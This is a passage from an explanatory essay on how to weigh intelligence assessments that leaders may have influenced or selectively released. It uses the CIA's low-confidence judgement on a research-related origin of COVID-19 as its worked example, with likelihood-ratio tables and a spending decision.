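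People also tend to choose *q* to suit the conclusion they prefer. Zlotnick noticed that an analyst's view of whether a report is accurate depends on what the analyst already believes. In 1962, analysts who doubted that the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba also doubted the refugees who reported seeing them. You can guard against this by settling on *q* before reading the verdict, or by asking what *q* you would give a director from the other party who had just published something equally convenient.

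### An announcement the leader did not want

Suppose instead that the agency announces that a laboratory origin is "less likely". In this model, it does so only if the analysts decided freely. The chance of this announcement is (1 − *q*) × 0.4 if the laboratory is the origin and (1 − *q*) × 0.7 if it is not. The (1 − *q*) cancels, so the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the reader's estimate falls from 50 to 36 per cent whatever *q* is. Influence makes such announcements rarer but does not reduce their weight as evidence. The National Intelligence Council's finding on Tren de Aragua also went against what the leadership wanted.

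Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that, in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

An exception arises if analysts lean against a new director's view to prove their independence. *Political Correctness*, an economic model of advice, describes an adviser who shares the listener's aims but has reason to misreport, because they fear a reputation for bias. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the analysts would say "less likely" regardless of the evidence, the ratio would be 0.52/0.76, or 0.68, and the reader's estimate would fall only to 41 per cent.

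### A finished paper that the leader chose to release

A leader who arrives after the analysts have finished can decide whether the public sees their conclusion, but cannot change it. Suppose there is one paper, and the new leader would publish it only if it favoured a laboratory origin. The public then sees a favourable paper 60 per cent of the time if the laboratory is the origin and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. The ratio is still 2, so the estimate is still 67 per cent. The leader's motive for publishing does not weaken the paper as evidence, as long as there was only one paper and its writers did not shape it to suit a leader they expected.

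If an unfavourable paper would have stayed secret, silence becomes evidence. A reader who starts at 50 per cent, knows that the paper exists and hears nothing should go down to 36 per cent. From the same start, the chance of an announcement is 45 per cent. A reader who goes up to 67 per cent when there is one, but stays at 50 when there is none, will end at 57.5 per cent on average, and so will drift towards the leader's view for no good reason.

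Economic work on this kind of sceptical reading goes back to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, which *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites. Schweitzer's team faced the same problem, which he compared to the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that did not bark. When necessary, the team added an item to the list, asking analysts how probable it was under each hypothesis that only the listed events would come to light.

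The public seldom knows whether an agency paper exists. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies this situation, in which the receiver does not know how much data the sender holds. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the agency wrote anything, its silence is weak evidence and lowers the estimate only from 50 to 45 per cent.

Selection does much more damage when the leader can choose among several papers. The next table treats the papers as independent, which usually overstates the effects.

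| What the leader had, and how the leader chose | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One paper, published because it was favourable | 2 | 67% |
| Two papers, and the leader publishes just one favourable one if there is any | About 1.65 | 62% |
| Two papers, and the leader publishes every favourable one, which turns out to be one | About 1.14 | 53% |
| Three papers, and the leader publishes every favourable one, which turns out to be one | About 0.65 | 40% |

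In the last row, the reader can infer that two unpublished papers went the other way, so a true and favourable paper ought to lower the estimate. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a more extreme example. A coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but we don't know which side. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If they would have reported those three flips however they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6 per cent. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what a person would believe from the disclosed results alone.

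A paper that a leader chose to publish can still be good evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. The reader has to work out how the leader chose what to publish and then weigh the evidence accordingly, which in the simplest case means counting it in full.

### An earlier judgement that somebody held back

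Now suppose the agency first published a no-call and then, under new leadership and without any new evidence, said a laboratory origin was "more likely". Some critics say the old leaders suppressed the finding, and others say the new leaders ordered it.

To compare these claims, let *s* be the chance that the earlier managers would hold back a finding in favour of a laboratory, and let *q* be, as before, the chance that the later announcement would follow the new leader's view whatever the evidence. Assume that the analysts would read the same evidence the same way twice, and that an uninfluenced review that does not favour a laboratory ends in a no-call. A no-call followed by "more likely" can then happen in two ways. Either the analysts favoured a laboratory both times and managers held back the first finding, or the analysts favoured it neither time and the later announcement followed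 the new leader's view. The likelihood ratio for the sequence is (0.6*s* + 0.4*q*) / (0.3*s* + 0.7*q*).

| Chance of earlier suppression, *s* | Chance of later influence, *q* | Estimate after the no-call | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 41% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 39% | 41% |

If suppression and influence are equally probable, the reader's estimate ends at 50 per cent. If influence is much more probable, the no-call was probably the analysts' real view, and the new announcement barely offsets it. Evidence about *s*, such as a rewritten draft or a formal complaint, therefore matters as much as evidence about the new leader.

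A reader who learns of a suppressed draft should not count it and the later announcement as two findings. If the same analysts drew both judgements from the same reports, the two count as one, like the judgements of agencies that share all their evidence, and the estimate is at most 67 per cent.

In the CIA's case, Erdman's testimony raises *s*, while the date of the assessment and the origin of the request both lower *q*. CBS News reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, ordered the classified review in December 2024, and a review ordered by Sullivan is an unlikely way to please Ratcliffe. A reader who finds Erdman fairly credible is therefore near the top row. But the CIA had low confidence in its judgement, and with 50 and 40 in place of 60 and 30, the top row gives 54 per cent instead of 61.

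### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts from the simple influence model with *q* at 0.2, which gave 61 per cent, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| *q* is 0.5 | 55% |
| The analysts' free choices are less reliable (50 and 40 instead of 60 and 30) | 54% |
| The reader has already counted all the evidence the agency used | 50% |
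| Influence succeeds more often when the leader is right (*q* is 0.3 if the laboratory is the origin, 0.1 if not) | 66% |
| The reader starts at 20% | 28% |
| The reader starts at 80% | 86% |

The starting estimate makes by far the largest difference. Someone who begins near the 21 per cent that surveyed experts gave on average to a research-related accident will still think an accident improbable after the announcement, and can reasonably do so. A starting estimate should come from evidence, not from the amount of coverage. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument over the virus's origin in July 2026, but a revived argument is not in itself a reason to change an estimate.

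A fair objection to the model is that pressure may fail against strong contrary evidence but succeed when the evidence leaves room for the leader's view. Readers could then still learn something about the evidence from a judgement that follows the leader. The row in which influence succeeds more often when the leader is right accounts for this, but no outsider can measure how much more often it succeeds, so *q* is only a rough estimate.

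Schweitzer cautioned that people treat numbers as more precise than they are. His team also found that a few analysts chose their probabilities to steer the result when the chart showed their names beside their lines. A private reader can also steer the result without noticing. It is safer to calculate a range and report it as, say, "somewhat above half".

### Questions to ask

Each of these questions for an agency bears on one of the numbers in the sum.

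- Which reports or arguments persuaded the analysts, and would they have expected to see them if the other explanation were true? (The gap between 60 and 30)
- When did they finish, and did they know by then who the next leader would be? (*q*)
- Has this leader published judgements that he or she disliked? (*q*)
- Did anybody change or hold back an earlier draft, and for what reason? (*s*)
- How many other reviews exist, and what did they conclude? (Selection)
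- Which evidence have other agencies already used? (Double counting)
- What would change the judgement? (How soon to look again)

The agency will often refuse to answer, as in the dispute over the COVID-19 records that Kamb described. In January 2025 the CIA promised to consider credible new reporting "that could change CIA's assessment", but did not say what sort of reporting that might be. When the agency does not answer a question, the reader should widen the range and not simply assume the worst.

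A reader of a news report only needs to check whether it gives the likelihood and the confidence level, mentions the explanation the agency did not prefer, and separates the date of the analysis from the date of release. A later story that quotes the same assessment in firmer words has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the reader's estimate.

### Reporting the judgement in a sentence

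| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Accurate | In an assessment finished before its new director took office and published on his orders, the CIA judged a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, but it had low confidence in that judgement and considered both plausible. |
| Too strong | The CIA has established that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. |
| Too dismissive | Trump's new CIA director has produced a lab-leak report that has no credibility. |

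The accurate sentence is long because it has to state the likelihood, the confidence level and the two dates separately. A writer with more room should add that the agency had no new intelligence.

Both mistakes appear in real statements. The subtitle of the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), "The True Origins of Covid-19", presents the question as settled. Senator Cotton was more accurate when he said the CIA had found the lab-leak theory "the most plausible explanation", but he left out the low confidence in that sentence. A spokesperson for China's embassy made the opposite mistake by saying the report had no credibility. The second faulty sentence also credits Ratcliffe with work that analysts did before he arrived.

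Accusations need the same care. The Washington Examiner headline *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* is accurate because "accuses" attributes the claim to Gabbard.

### When ten points change a decision

Suppose a health ministry is considering two programmes, each costing £10 million. Stricter laboratory inspections would prevent £100 million of future damage if the last pandemic came from a laboratory, and nothing otherwise. Monitoring live-animal markets would prevent £125 million if it came from animals, and nothing otherwise. These are crude assumptions, since either route could cause the next pandemic, whatever caused the last one.

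| | Laboratory origin at 50% | Laboratory origin at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net gain from inspections | £40 million | £50 million |
| Expected net gain from market monitoring | £52.5 million | £40 million |
| Best choice with £20 million | Both | Both |
| Best choice with £10 million | Market monitoring | Inspections |

With £20 million, the ministry should pay for both programmes at either estimate, so its officials do not need to argue about whether the CIA's analysts were under pressure. Inspections are worth their cost if the probability of a laboratory origin is above 10 per cent, and market monitoring is worth its cost if that probability is below 92 per cent.

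With only £10 million, the best choice switches at about 56 per cent. In the simple model, a reader who starts at 50 per cent moves to 61 per cent if *q* is 0.2, which favours inspections, and to 55 per cent if *q* is 0.5, which favours the markets. Because the choice depends on *q*, the ministry would have good reason to find out who asked for the assessment and what the analysts had written before. It would lose little by choosing wrongly so close to the switching point, since at 55 per cent the two programmes differ by only about £1 million in expected gain.
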